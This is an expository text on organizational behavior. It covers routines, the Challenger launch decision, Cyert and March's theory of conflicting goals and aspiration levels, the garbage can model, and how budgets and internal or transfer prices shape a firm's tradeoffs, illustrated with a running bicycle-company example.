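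The game uses the two, three and four of hearts and the two, three and four of clubs. Each of the two players holds one card, and the other four lie on the table, two face up and two face down. One of the face-up cards is on a spot called the target, and the players must get the two of hearts there. They take turns either passing or exchanging the card in their hand for one on the table. One player, the Colorkeeper, can exchange with the target only if both cards are the same color, and the other, the Numberkeeper, only if both have the same number. The players can't see each other's cards, and they share a reward that is larger the faster they finish.

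Suppose the four of clubs is on the target, the two of clubs is the other face-up card, and the Numberkeeper holds the two of hearts. The pair can get the two of hearts onto the target in four moves. The Colorkeeper picks up the two of clubs, the Numberkeeper passes, the Colorkeeper exchanges the two of clubs for the four of clubs on the target, and the Numberkeeper exchanges the two of hearts for the two of clubs. Alternatively, the Numberkeeper could replace the four of clubs with the four of hearts, and the Colorkeeper could then replace that with the two of hearts. This path takes at least five moves with these cards, but it is quicker with others. The partners have to settle on the same path, because each path requires a different player to put the two of hearts on the target.

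At the start of a hand, each player sees three cards, and the other three could be in any of six arrangements. Planning for all six would be too much for most people. Egidi found that players instead learned a few simple rules, such as "if the four of clubs is on the target, look for the two of clubs" and "if I have the card my partner needs, put it face up". Together, the two players' rules produced a sequence of moves that neither player had planned. Some pairs played much better than others. On one deal, several pairs finished with the same five moves, while another took at least 20.

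Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that each player stores a part of the routine in procedural memory, which holds skills such as riding a bicycle. Cohen later wrote that such memory works fast, fades slowly and is hard to put into words, and that a situation that only looks familiar can trigger it. Experienced players got their next card ready while waiting for a move they knew their partner would make.

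The clearest evidence that pairs keep a routine when the task changes comes from a later experiment by Egidi and Alessandro Narduzzo, described in Bonini and Egidi's *Cognitive traps in individual and organizational behavior* (1999). For the first 15 hands, 30 pairs received cards that favored the path through the two of clubs, and another 30 received cards that favored the path through the four of hearts. All 60 pairs then played the same 27 hands, for which the two paths were equally efficient on average. Each group tended to keep the path it had learned, though only 10 of the 60 pairs used a single path for all 27 hands. Most pairs therefore had a strong habit but could depart from it.

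People playing in pairs might stick to a path only because switching would confuse their partner. Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni (2022), in *Target-the-Two*, removed that reason by having one person play both roles. Their experiment had 480 participants at a music festival in southern Italy. The same path was always best for the first 16 hands, and the best path varied for the next 16. Several players kept using the familiar path when it was worse, including some who had mastered the first phase. So habit alone can keep a routine going, though it may not be the only cause in pairs.

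The habit wasn't always a mistake. Among players who had done poorly in the first phase, those who stuck to one path did better than those who explored. The explorers were slower and often missed the best path anyway. Among players who had done well, the explorers were also slower but needed fewer moves.

### Finding a ship's position

The card players each knew the goal and most of the rules. Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) describes a routine with a finer division of labor, on the bridge of a large US Navy ship. On the open sea, one sailor could work out the ship's position alone. Near land, a team did it because the position had to be updated every few minutes, which didn't give one person enough time.

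A sailor on each side of the ship looked through a sighting device at landmarks, such as a lighthouse or a tower, and read their compass directions. A recorder told the sailors by telephone when to take the readings and wrote down what they reported. A plotter then drew a line on the chart from each landmark along the reported direction. The ship had to be on each line, so it was where the lines crossed. Two lines nearly always cross, even if one is wrong, so the team used three, which formed a small triangle if the readings were good and a large one if something had gone wrong.

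The plotter then estimated where the ship would be at the next reading, which helped the team choose landmarks for that reading. If the readings were three minutes apart, the plotter could add two zeros to the ship's speed in knots (nautical miles per hour) to get the approximate distance it would travel in yards. A ship moving at 10 knots covers about 1,000 yards in three minutes, because a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour.

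The sailors at the sighting devices didn't need to know where the ship was, and the plotter could work without seeing the lighthouse. Hutchins argued that the team as a whole computed the position, using its instruments, its chart and the order in which people spoke. The chart's makers had already done much of the work by measuring where every landmark stood.

### Procedures in the wrong place

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) used routines to explain puzzles in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, but then built the launch sites without camouflage and in layouts that American analysts recognized from photographs of Soviet bases. A single planner who wanted secrecy would be unlikely to do both. Allison's organizational model treats a government's actions as the output of large organizations that follow standard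 procedures. On this account, the transport units followed procedures for secrecy, while the construction crews built the sites as they always had at home, where they didn't need to hide them.

Cohen retells a smaller example from the same book. Soviet soldiers had orders to land in Havana in civilian clothes to avoid detection. They did, but then they formed neat ranks on the dock and marched away.

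Critics accepted that procedures matter but thought Allison had given them too much weight. Stephen Krasner argued in 1972 that presidents choose their advisers and can overrule the agencies when they care enough, so blaming the bureaucracy excuses leaders from responsibility. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond objected in 1992 that Allison had stressed how routines constrain an organization and neglected what they make possible. Simple rules can combine into sophisticated behavior, as they do in a chess program, and no navy could blockade an island without routines. Bad advice to the Soviet leadership may also help explain the missing camouflage. According to later Soviet accounts, officials who had visited Cuba told the leadership that palm trees would hide the missiles.

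A procedure can also go wrong by outliving its purpose. In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) describe organizations as learning by turning past lessons into routines. A routine may preserve what to do but not the reason for it. Suppose the wheel plant once received a batch of brittle spokes and began to test every spoke by hand. Ten years later, it has changed suppliers and nobody remembers the bad batch. The workers still test every spoke, and a manager who wants to save money can't tell whether the test is pointless or the only thing that prevents accidents.

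Levitt and March also described the competency trap, in which people get so good at an inferior method that a better one looks worse when they try it. For example, the paint shop takes 10 minutes per frame. A new method would take 12 minutes per frame for the first 1,000 frames and 7 after that. The shop would lose 2,000 minutes while learning and then save 3 minutes per frame, so it would come out ahead after another 667 frames. A manager who judges the method after a two-week trial will reject it.

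### Drift

The people in these examples kept their procedure after circumstances changed, but people can also formally keep a procedure while their standards slip. On January 28, 1986, rubber seals in a booster rocket failed to hold back hot gas, and the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces how engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had come to accept damage to such seals.

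The shuttle's original design allowed for no damage to the seals. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one seal by 0.053 inches. They analyzed the problem, and tests suggested that a seal would still work with almost twice as much erosion. They therefore classed the damage as an acceptable risk, and when it appeared again on later flights, it was within their experience. In 1985 gas burned through one seal and damaged its backup. Managers made the problem a formal constraint on launching, then waived the constraint for each flight that followed.

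Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. At each decision, the group compared the latest damage with what it had already accepted, not with the original design, so small steps added up to a large one. More surprisingly, she claims that people mostly followed the rules. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying because the forecast was far colder than for any earlier flight. NASA's review procedure required arguments backed by numbers, and the engineers' temperature data were patchy, since seals had also been damaged on a warm day. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers reversed it.

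Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had argued against the launch, did not accept so much emphasis on the procedure. He blamed managers who knew of the danger and overrode the people who understood it best. Both accounts can be partly right. The managers had a choice that night, but years of accepted damage had made the launch easier to defend than it would have been in 1981.

### Routines that change in use

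In a 2003 article, Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland distinguished people's general idea of a routine (its ostensive aspect) from what particular people do on a particular day (its performative aspect). "How we hire people" is an idea, while each hiring involves different candidates, delays and exceptions. People use the idea to decide what to do next, but what they do can also change the idea, so Feldman and Pentland objected to treating routines as fixed programs.

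Feldman and colleagues trace this view to fieldwork. Pentland and Henry Rueter found in 1994 that people varied more in how they carried out a routine than earlier researchers had recognized. Feldman reported in 2000 that routines could be a source of continuous change, after observing the housing office of a large university for several years. Its staff repeated the same tasks every year, such as hiring assistants and moving students in, but changed how they did them when they were disappointed with the results or saw in them something better to aim for.

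Hutchins saw a much faster change. As the ship he was studying entered a harbor, it lost power and its main compass stopped working. The team now had to calculate each landmark's true direction by adding four numbers: the ship's heading on a magnetic compass, two corrections to that heading, and the landmark's angle from the bow. Doing this separately for three landmarks takes nine additions. If someone first adds up the heading and its corrections, which are the same for all three landmarks, the team needs only five. At first the sailors added the numbers in varying orders and made mistakes. After a few dozen calculations, they settled into a stable and efficient division of the work. Hutchins concluded that nobody had designed it and that each sailor had only adjusted to what the next one seemed to need.

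The housing staff and the sailors improved their routines, while the shuttle engineers' standards slipped, but all of them used their latest experience to decide what to do next. The sailors had the advantage of seeing a bad result on the chart within minutes. At NASA, every successful landing seemed to confirm that the damaged seals were safe enough.

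## How do firms act while their goals conflict?

The bicycle company's truce over rush orders settles one quarrel between the sales staff and the production manager, but they still disagree about how many models to sell and how many bicycles to keep in stock. A truce also may not survive much pressure. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations, cites a study of product development by Salvato and Rerup in which such truces stopped working when people had to pursue good design and efficiency together. Cyert and March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* that a firm can act without settling its conflicts.

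### The firm as a coalition

Cyert and March described the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers, customers and others who want different things from it. Members stay as long as they value what they get from the coalition more than what they give up. They also bargain, and win one another's support with what Cyert and March called side payments.

Some side payments are in money, but many are policy commitments, which are promises about what the firm will do. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. Such a promise would be hard to write into an enforceable contract. It also changes what the school does, and therefore affects how much there is to divide as well as who gets it.

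At the bicycle company, the sales director might support a new factory only if the company promises to fill 95% of orders from stock. The finance director might support it only if the company promises never to keep more than 5,500 bicycles in stock. Both promises become company goals, although nobody has checked whether the company can keep both.

Cyert and March listed five goals that firms typically have, for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Each matters most to a different group. A higher price may increase profit but reduce market share, and steady production fills the warehouse whenever sales drop. Cyert and March had the impression that most managers spend much more time and energy managing their own coalition than dealing with the outside world.

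### Acting without agreement

In quasi-resolution of conflict, a firm acts despite its conflicting goals by using procedures that leave the conflict unsettled. Cyert and March described four such procedures, which firms often combine.

One way firms act while their goals conflict is through local rationality, in which each department makes decisions with its own goal in mind. For example, the production staff try to keep output steady, while the sales staff try to sell more. This resembles Simon's way of dividing a large aim into smaller ones, except that the bicycle company's departments may have goals that can't all be met, whereas the fire chief and the firefighter both want to put out fires.

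Another is to require only that a decision be acceptable to each department. Suppose the sales department can reach its target at any price up to $420 per bicycle, and the finance department can reach its own at any price of $400 or more. Both would accept $410. If each insisted on the best price for its own goal, the sales department might demand $350 and the finance department $480. Acceptable-level rules make agreement easier, but they leave open which price between $400 and $420 to choose.

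If no option is acceptable to everyone, the firm can deal with conflicting goals one at a time, so nobody has to decide how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. This is called sequential attention to goals. Cyert and March compared it to a government that is under pressure to move both left and right, and does first one and then the other.

Organizational slack, meaning resources beyond what is needed to keep an organization's participants contributing, absorbs much of the remaining conflict. Examples are wages higher than the minimum workers would accept and more machines than the factory needs. Suppose the production manager wants to use 2,700 bicycles' worth of weekly capacity for long runs, and the sales staff want 300 rush orders a week. A factory with a capacity of 3,200 can do both, but if the capacity is 2,800, someone has to give way. The spare machines cost money every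 week, so slack is an expensive way to avoid a small conflict.

### Aspiration levels and search

A department can't tell whether a result is acceptable without an aspiration level. Cyert and March proposed that a firm bases each new aspiration level on its previous one, its own latest result and the results of comparable firms:

A(new) = w₁ × A(old) + w₂ × own result + w₃ × comparable firms' result

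The three weights add up to 1. Suppose the bicycle company aimed to fill 95% of orders from stock but filled only 90%, while its rivals filled 92%. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its new aspiration level is 92.9%. If these results continue, the level eventually settles at 90.8%, slightly above the 90% the company achieves.

When results fall below the aspiration level, people start looking for a solution. Cyert and March called this problemistic search. People first look close to the symptom and to what the firm already does, and look further only if that fails. If deliveries are late, for example, the managers first question the delivery drivers, although the real cause may be a frame that takes too long to paint. People stop searching once results are acceptable again. A maximizer would keep searching as long as the expected benefit exceeded the cost, whether or not anything had gone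 wrong.

The rule also explains how slack builds up. When results improve quickly, aspirations lag behind, so the firm earns more than its members have learned to demand. When results fall, the members still demand what they are used to, and the firm uses up its slack to satisfy them.

Keum argues in *Strategic Upward Striving* that firms aim at round numbers that outsiders notice, such as $1 billion in revenue, as well as at goals based on their past results. Researchers usually can't observe firms' aspiration levels, so they estimate them, often from an industry average.

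### Cutting stock and restoring service

The promises to the sales and finance directors show how sequential attention can produce a cycle. Suppose the company can immediately fill 90% of orders with 5,000 bicycles in stock, 94% with 6,000 and 97% with 7,000, so no stock level meets both the 5,500-bicycle limit and the 95% service goal. The managers work on whichever goal the company has just missed.

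| Half-year | Bicycles in stock | Orders filled at once | Goal missed | Managers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 97% | Inventory | Reduce the stock |
| 2 | 5,000 | 90% | Service | Build more bicycles |
| 3 | 7,000 | 97% | Inventory | Reduce the stock |
| 4 | 5,000 | 90% | Service | Build more bicycles |

Each response solves the latest problem and causes the next one. To find out what this costs, suppose the company receives 10,000 orders every six months. Keeping a bicycle in stock for six months costs $35, and the company loses $100 in profit on each order it can't fill immediately.

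| Bicycles in stock | Cost of stock | Lost profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $175,000 | $100,000 | $275,000 |
| 6,000 | $210,000 | $60,000 | $270,000 |
| 7,000 | $245,000 | $30,000 | $275,000 |

The company would do best to keep 6,000 bicycles in stock, but it would then miss both goals, so a manager who proposed this would seem to have failed.

If the company can adjust its stock by slightly changing normal production, the cycle costs an average of $275,000 per half-year, only $5,000 more than the best policy. The directors could easily spend more than that on meetings to agree on a compromise. But suppose the company has to pay $30,000 in overtime whenever it builds up stock and give $100,000 in discounts whenever it clears the warehouse. The company is then paying to reverse its own decisions, as the board did when it kept buying and selling the same warehouse. The overtime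 and discounts add an average of $65,000 per half-year, so the cycle now costs $70,000 more than the best policy.

Alternating can even be better than a fixed compromise if circumstances alternate too. Suppose an unfilled order costs $150 in summer, when customers go to a rival, but only $50 in winter, when most of them wait. If the firm stocks 7,000 bicycles in summer and 5,000 in winter, its average cost per half-year is $257,500, compared with $270,000 if it always stocks 6,000. Alternating is therefore worthwhile if changing the stock costs less than the $12,500 it saves each half-year. But if the cycle is out of step with the seasons, the average cost rises to $292,500.

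The cycle may also end by itself if the managers adjust their aspirations to the company's own results. These aspirations then drift toward the averages over the cycle, 6,000 bicycles and 93.5% of orders. A stock of 6,000 roughly meets both goals, so the managers can stop once they try it. But if rivals do better on both goals, comparison with them may keep the aspirations too high to meet.

In *Oscillations in Organizational Attention*, Liu, Mahmoud and colleagues simulated an organization that moves resources toward whichever of two goals is further below its aspiration level. New resources take time to improve performance. Resources kept moving back and forth when progress on each goal harmed the other, but the allocation settled when progress on each helped the other. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* reports simulations of two competing firms that differed only in how readily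 they reacted to certain problems, such as conflicts between goals. Firms that reacted more readily had higher costs. These simulations show what the theory implies, but not how often real firms behave this way.

### Evidence from insurers, carmakers and factories

Greve (2008), in *A behavioral theory of firm growth*, ran the first statistical test of sequential attention, 45 years after Cyert and March's book. He studied general insurance companies and assumed that managers want their companies to be about as large as comparable firms. Companies that fell short of this size grew more, especially if they had already met their performance goals. We would expect this if managers deal with performance first and turn to size once performance is satisfactory. But companies that perform well also have more money to spend on growth, which could produce a similar pattern without any change in attention.

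*Content and process* describes another study that fits the same order of priorities. Rowley and colleagues (2016) examined whether firms adopted practices that would improve their score on a public rating of corporate governance. Firms with both low profits and a low rating were the least likely to adopt them.

A manager with two goals who has met one can only turn to the other, but the theory doesn't say which goal comes next when there are three. *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals* (Hu, 2012) therefore examined fuel efficiency, safety and reliability in 152 car models sold in the United States between 1980 and 2009. Each model had been on the market for more than ten years, with about 20 years of data on average. Hu rated every model from 1 to 5 on each goal, mostly using *Consumer Reports* data, and used the average rating of similar cars as the aspiration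 level. For example, a pickup truck's makers would compare its fuel efficiency with that of other pickups.

Hu then tested whether a shortfall on one goal changed how strongly ratings responded to a shortfall on another. When a model was below average in both fuel efficiency and safety, its fuel efficiency responded more strongly than when only fuel efficiency was low, and its safety responded more weakly than when only safety was low. So fuel efficiency seemed to have priority when both goals needed work. Hu found no such interaction between safety and reliability.

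Carmakers have to meet legal standards for safety and fuel efficiency every year, and a specialist in one field can't always work in another. Hu therefore concluded that they can shift only some of their attention and effort from one goal to the next. In 2010, after Toyota recalled cars over safety problems, one of its managers told *Automotive News* that the demand for safety engineers was forcing the company to rebalance its resources, which might delay some new products.

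The car results depend heavily on what the makers were aiming for, which Hu had to guess. When Hu repeated the analysis assuming that makers of above-average models compare themselves with the top quarter of similar cars, a safety shortfall seemed to draw attention away from fuel efficiency instead of toward it. The ratings also reflect engineering, not just attention. In another part of the study, higher fuel efficiency in one year predicted lower safety in the next, but lighter cars could produce that link even if managers' priorities never changed.

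In *Multiple Organization Goals with Feedback* (2018), a later version of the research, Hu and Richard Bettis emphasize that managers can learn the wrong lessons when one change affects several results. Suppose the bicycle company switches to a lighter but weaker frame in the same year it improves its brakes. If the number of accidents doesn't change, the managers may decide that the new brakes made no difference, even though they prevented as many accidents as the frame caused.

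Pursuing many goals at once can also make it hard to change anything. In *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009) simulated organizations that had to improve on many weakly related measures. Members couldn't find changes that improved every measure, so performance stopped improving. This was less of a problem when organizations concentrated on a few goals, gave different goals to different units or pursued different goals at different times. The last two remedies closely resemble local rationality and sequential attention, so these procedures may help a firm even when its members' interests don't conflict.

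French manufacturing firms show a milder version of the problem. Sengul's *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* summarizes a 2020 study, conducted with Tomasz Obloj, which found that firms tended to improve on a measure, such as market share, when they made it a goal. The more goals they pursued at once, the less likely they were to improve on any one of them. This effect was weaker for firms whose employees often coordinated face to face or received performance-based pay, and stronger for those that relied on information technology to coordinate. According to *Content and process*, extra goals hurt performance on market share, cost and exports, but not on revenue or profit margins.

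Managers may also turn to a goal because it makes their performance look better. Pino Audia and Sebastien Brion found in 2007 that people tended to shift their attention from a main goal to a secondary one when performance was low on the first and high on the second. A sales manager who misses a profit target might start to talk about market share. This is the opposite of problemistic search, since the manager's attention moves away from the shortfall.

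### When survival is at stake

Airlines have to balance profit against safety, and a crash can threaten the whole company. Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve studied what airlines did after accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. An airline can replace models that seem unsafe, but it usually has to sell the old planes at a discount and pay a premium for new ones. If airlines dealt with profit first, those with low profits should be slower to replace these models.

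INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that airlines with low profits were more likely than more profitable ones to respond to safety problems by selling aircraft. Among airlines with better-than-average safety records, those with low profits increased aircraft sales by 55% after an accident, compared with 29% for those with high profits. Among airlines with worse records, those with low profits were 50% more likely to sell aircraft than those with higher profits. Gaba and Greve argue that managers who miss several goals start to worry about the firm's survival and give priority to the goal that matters most for it. A profitable airline can more easily survive another accident. An airline short of money might also sell planes to raise cash, but that would explain the sales better than it would explain buying safer replacements.

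Airline safety depends on daily operations as well as the fleet. Research by Peter Madsen, described by BYU (Brigham Young University), found that airlines' accident risk was highest when they were very close to their financial targets and fell as they moved further above or below them. People may be most tempted to cut corners when a small saving would decide whether the airline reaches its target. According to INSEAD Knowledge, safety records also tend to get worse when profits are low. Top managers decide which planes to replace, while people lower down make most of the decisions about daily costs. The same airline could therefore buy safer planes and become less careful in its daily operations.

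Danger can also make managers avoid risks that they would otherwise take to catch up. In *Less Likely to Fail*, Audia and Greve (2006) found that poor performance made small shipbuilders less likely to expand their factories, but not large ones, which could better survive a mistake. *Variable Risk Preferences in New Venture Growth and Survival* (Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie, 2017) examined 14,760 new professional-services firms and found that their attitudes to risk changed as they grew and aged.

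### The garbage can

Cyert and March's managers know which problem they are trying to solve. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes a more disorderly kind of organization, the "organized anarchy". Its members are unsure what they want, don't fully understand how their methods work, and come and go as their time allows. Universities were a main example.

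In such an organization, people come to a meeting about one thing wanting to discuss another. Someone who has wanted new software for years proposes it as the answer to whatever is on the agenda. Cohen and colleagues treated each occasion for a decision as a garbage can into which people throw problems and solutions. The decision depends largely on which people, problems and solutions happen to be there.

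Their computer simulation has ten people, ten decisions and 20 problems, and runs for 20 periods. The decisions and problems arrive gradually. In each period, each person and each unsolved problem goes to the available decision that seems closest to completion. Each problem takes a certain amount of energy to solve, and 60% of the energy each person supplies is effective. The organization makes a decision once the effective energy spent on it at least equals the energy required by all the problems attached to it.

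Suppose three people have to choose a site for a new warehouse, and two problems, late deliveries and staff parking, have become attached to the choice. Each problem takes 2.2 units of energy to solve. Each person supplies 0.55 units per meeting, of which 0.33 are effective. Together they supply 0.99 effective units per meeting, so they need five meetings to reach the 4.4 units that the two problems require. Cohen and colleagues call making a choice by solving its attached problems a decision by resolution.

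But suppose that after two meetings, the people who complain about deliveries and parking take both complaints to a budget meeting. With the complaints gone, the committee picks a site at once and solves neither problem. This is called a decision by flight. If the committee had picked a site before anyone raised the problems, it would have made a decision by oversight.

Cohen and colleagues ran the simulation 324 times, varying how much energy the problems required, who had access to which decisions and how energy was spread among the members. Organizations usually made decisions by flight or oversight, unless they had few demands on their energy or tight limits on which decisions problems could move to. An organization in the model can look busy and decisive while leaving most of its problems unsolved. Important decisions were less likely to solve problems than unimportant ones.

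Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the original program and found that the simulated people moved in lockstep, because people who can take part in the same decisions follow the same rule and so tend to go to the same one. The verbal theory had described people who drift in and out more or less by chance, so Bendor and colleagues concluded that the simulation and the theory were incompatible. They also thought the verbal theory was too loose a basis for scientific progress.

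In *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, Olsen (2001) replied that the critics' plan to rescue parts of the theory was alien to its spirit. Olsen wanted to explore the limits of explaining politics as a rational choice of means to ends, and saw the critique as closer to tribal warfare between schools of thought. Scholars can share Olsen's aim of exploring those limits and still accept that the 1972 program doesn't represent the theory well.

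Later researchers built new versions of the garbage can model. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, gave people, opportunities, solutions and problems separate roles in the program. The Computational Model Library's *The Garbage Can Model* describes a reconstruction in which members can also pass difficult problems to colleagues. Most decisions still solved no problem, and members kept facing the same problems. But passing problems on and postponing decisions did not always harm the organization.

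In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi put human players into a setting based on the original simulation. Most followed a strategy consistent with the model, but some did not. This variety helped the players coordinate when they were uncertain but made it harder for the group to learn how to do better. The experiment supports the model's assumption about how people choose among decisions. It can't show how many real organizations are as loosely arranged as the model.

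### Talk for some, action for others

A firm can keep conflicting goals apart by dealing with them one after another. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson argued that organizations can also keep inconsistent demands apart by satisfying some groups with talk, others with formal decisions and others with action.

Suppose environmental groups want the bicycle company to use recycled aluminum, while its customers want cheap bicycles. The chief executive gives speeches about recycling, and the board sets a recycling target for ten years from now, but the purchasing department keeps buying the cheapest metal. The environmental groups get the speeches and the target, and the customers get the low prices.

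Brunsson claimed that when an organization faces conflicting demands, talk in one direction may make action in that direction less likely, although people usually expect talk to lead to decisions and decisions to lead to action. Suppose a chief executive gives speeches in favor of using recycled metal. The speeches reduce the pressure to use it, which makes it easier for the firm to go on buying cheaper metal. Nobody has to plan this, since the chief executive may sincerely believe the speeches while the purchasing manager is only trying to stay within the budget.

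Brunsson did not think such hypocrisy was always bad. A company that had to act on everything it said might have to stay silent about values it couldn't yet act on, or might please one group so completely that it lost the support of another. But hypocrisy works only on people who care what the company says and can't easily check what it does. If the environmental groups start to test the frames, speeches will no longer satisfy them.

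The claim is hard to test because a company that is slow to keep a sincere promise looks much like one whose promise has replaced action. A researcher would need to know whether the company would have done more if it had said less. The company also appears coherent if judged only by its purchases, which consistently favor cheap metal, but not if its speeches and targets are counted too.

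## Do budgets and internal prices make a firm's tradeoffs consistent?

The bicycle company's metal purchases are consistent because one department makes them all. Consistency is harder when several divisions spend from the same pool of money. If a firm allocates money consistently, the last dollar invested in each division earns the same return, after adjusting for risk. Otherwise the firm could earn more by moving a dollar from one division to another.

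Firms try to make their tradeoffs consistent by using budgets, which limit what each division can spend, and internal prices. An internal price is what one part of a firm charges another, or a rate that head office sets for using a shared resource.

### A common price for money

Suppose the bicycle company now owns a second division, which makes electric motors. The bicycle division may invest only in projects that earn at least 12% a year, a minimum known as its hurdle rate. The motor division's hurdle rate is 6%. The bicycle division turns down a $100 million factory that would earn 10%, while the motor division spends $100 million on one that earns 7%. If the two factories are equally risky, the company would earn $3 million more a year by funding the bicycle division's factory instead. Any common hurdle rate between 7% and 10% would have prevented the mistake.

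A dealer could even use the two rates as a money pump. Suppose the bicycle division owns a building that will bring in $10 million a year indefinitely. At 12%, the division values the building at 10/0.12, or about $83 million, while the motor division, at 6%, values it at about $167 million. The dealer buys the building from the bicycle division for $90 million and sells it to the motor division for $160 million. Both managers think they got a good deal, but the company has the same building and $70 million less.

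To find the right common rate, let f₁(k₁) and f₂(k₂) be what the divisions earn each year from investing k₁ and k₂, and let K be the total available. The standard way to maximize f₁ + f₂ within this limit is to attach a multiplier, λ, to the limit:

L = f₁(k₁) + f₂(k₂) + λ(K − k₁ − k₂)

If both divisions receive some money, a small change in k₁ or k₂ must leave L unchanged at the best allocation, so

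f₁′(k₁) = f₂′(k₂) = λ

Here f′ is the return on a division's last dollar. The multiplier, which is the internal price of money, therefore equals the return both divisions earn on their last dollar and the return the company would earn on one more.

Suppose the company has $100 million. The first dollar invested in bicycles earns 20%, the first dollar in motors earns 14%, and in both divisions the return falls by one percentage point for every $10 million invested. The best allocation is $80 million for bicycles and $20 million for motors, where the last dollar in each division earns 12%.

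Head office can find this allocation without knowing the divisions' projects. It can announce a trial rate and ask how much each division would invest. At 10% they ask for $140 million in total, at 14% for $60 million, and at 12% for exactly $100 million. Alternatively, it can propose budgets and ask each division what its last dollar would earn. With $50 million each, bicycles would earn 15% and the other division 9%, so head office shifts money toward bicycles until the two returns match. Economists studied both methods in the 1950s and 1960s, partly as ways to run planned economies.

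Both methods rely on returns falling steadily as a division invests more, and on people answering honestly. Neither would have identified the disc brakes as a good investment, because they pay off only if the frame and wheel plants change together.

Annual budgets can also make tradeoffs inconsistent over time. If a department loses any money it hasn't spent by the end of the year, its manager may buy things in the last week that would have seemed wasteful a month earlier. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found in 2017 that US federal agencies spent almost five times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week. Information technology projects that began that week also got lower quality ratings.

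### Prices for parts

Divisions that supply one another need a transfer price, which is the price one division charges another. In 1956, the economist Jack Hirshleifer analyzed how to set it. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* summarizes the rule that textbooks took from him, which is to use the market price or, if there is none, the marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit).

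Suppose a bicycle company's wheel plant can make an extra wheel for $30, but charges the assembly department $45 to help cover its overheads. A shop offers $400 each for some extra bicycles, which each need two wheels and $320 of other parts and labor. At $45 per wheel, each bicycle seems to cost $410, so the assembly manager refuses the order. But each bicycle would cost the company only $380, so it loses $20 of profit per bicycle by refusing. If the plant could sell every wheel to outsiders for $45, however, using two in a bicycle would mean giving up $90 in sales, and the manager would be right to refuse.

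The marginal-cost rule assumes that neither division's output affects the other's operating costs, and that one division's outside sales don't reduce demand for the other's product. The rule is also hard to apply, because head office seldom knows the marginal cost of each product. The plant's manager knows more about the plant's costs but has a reason to overstate them, since a plant that sells at a marginal cost of $30 earns nothing toward its overheads.

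Taxes can give a firm a reason to set a different transfer price. In an example from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Ford ships engines from Germany to Mexico, where corporate taxes are lower. A low transfer price would move taxable profit to Mexico, but the German managers might feel cheated when they saw their bonuses.

### When an order works better than a price

Head office could also order a certain number of wheels. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman assumed that head office must choose between an order and a price before it knows the costs, and worked out when the order is better.

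Suppose head office expects that, at an output of 10,000 wheels, one more wheel will cost $30 to make and be worth $30 to the company. The marginal cost rises by $1 with every additional thousand wheels. Head office can order 10,000 wheels, or it can offer $30 per wheel and let the plant decide how many to make. If metal prices then rise and every wheel costs $6 more, a plant with an order still makes 10,000, while a plant offered the fixed price cuts its output to 4,000, where its marginal cost is $30 again. If each additional wheel is worth less to the company than the one before, the order produces too many wheels and the price too few. Which mistake is worse depends on how quickly that value falls.

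| Fall in value per extra 1,000 wheels | Best output | Loss from ordering 10,000 | Loss from offering $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 8,000 | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| $0.50 | 6,000 | $12,000 | $3,000 |

If b is the rate at which marginal value falls, c the rate at which marginal cost rises, and σ² the variance of the error about costs, the average advantage of a price over an order is

σ²(c − b) / 2c²

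An order is therefore better when the value of an additional unit changes faster than its cost. Weitzman's example was an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. An official who sets a price per flight may get too few, which would be a disaster, or more than anyone can use. For the same reason, the bicycle company should order as many pairs of wheels as it has frames. For safety spending, a price such as the ceiling of $100,000 per injury prevented is probably better, because preventing a second injury is worth about as much as preventing the first.

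### General Motors and the multidivisional firm

A multidivisional firm leaves daily operations to its divisions, while a head office allocates capital and monitors results. General Motors became the best-known example. Its founder, William Durant, bought many car and parts makers and left them largely alone. Each division kept its own bank accounts, so the head office had to ask the divisions for cash. Division heads sat on the executive committee and voted for one another's projects, which the executive John Pratt later described as horse trading.

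When car sales collapsed in 1920, General Motors' divisions had bought far more materials than they needed. The company ran short of money, and Durant left. Alfred Sloan, who became president in 1923, helped build a head office that pooled the divisions' cash, reviewed large investments and compared divisions by their return on capital. The divisions still made and sold the cars.

The historian Alfred Chandler described similar changes at DuPont, Standard Oil of New Jersey and Sears in *Strategy and Structure* (1962). He argued that as these companies grew and entered new markets, daily decisions overwhelmed their top managers, who then set up divisions to free themselves for longer-term planning. Oliver Williamson built on this history and hypothesized that large firms with this structure come closer to maximizing profit than large firms organized into functions such as sales and manufacturing.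 Division heads answer for profits that head office can compare, rather than defending one function as a head of sales does. The divisions also need little from one another from day to day, which makes the firm nearly decomposable in Simon's sense.

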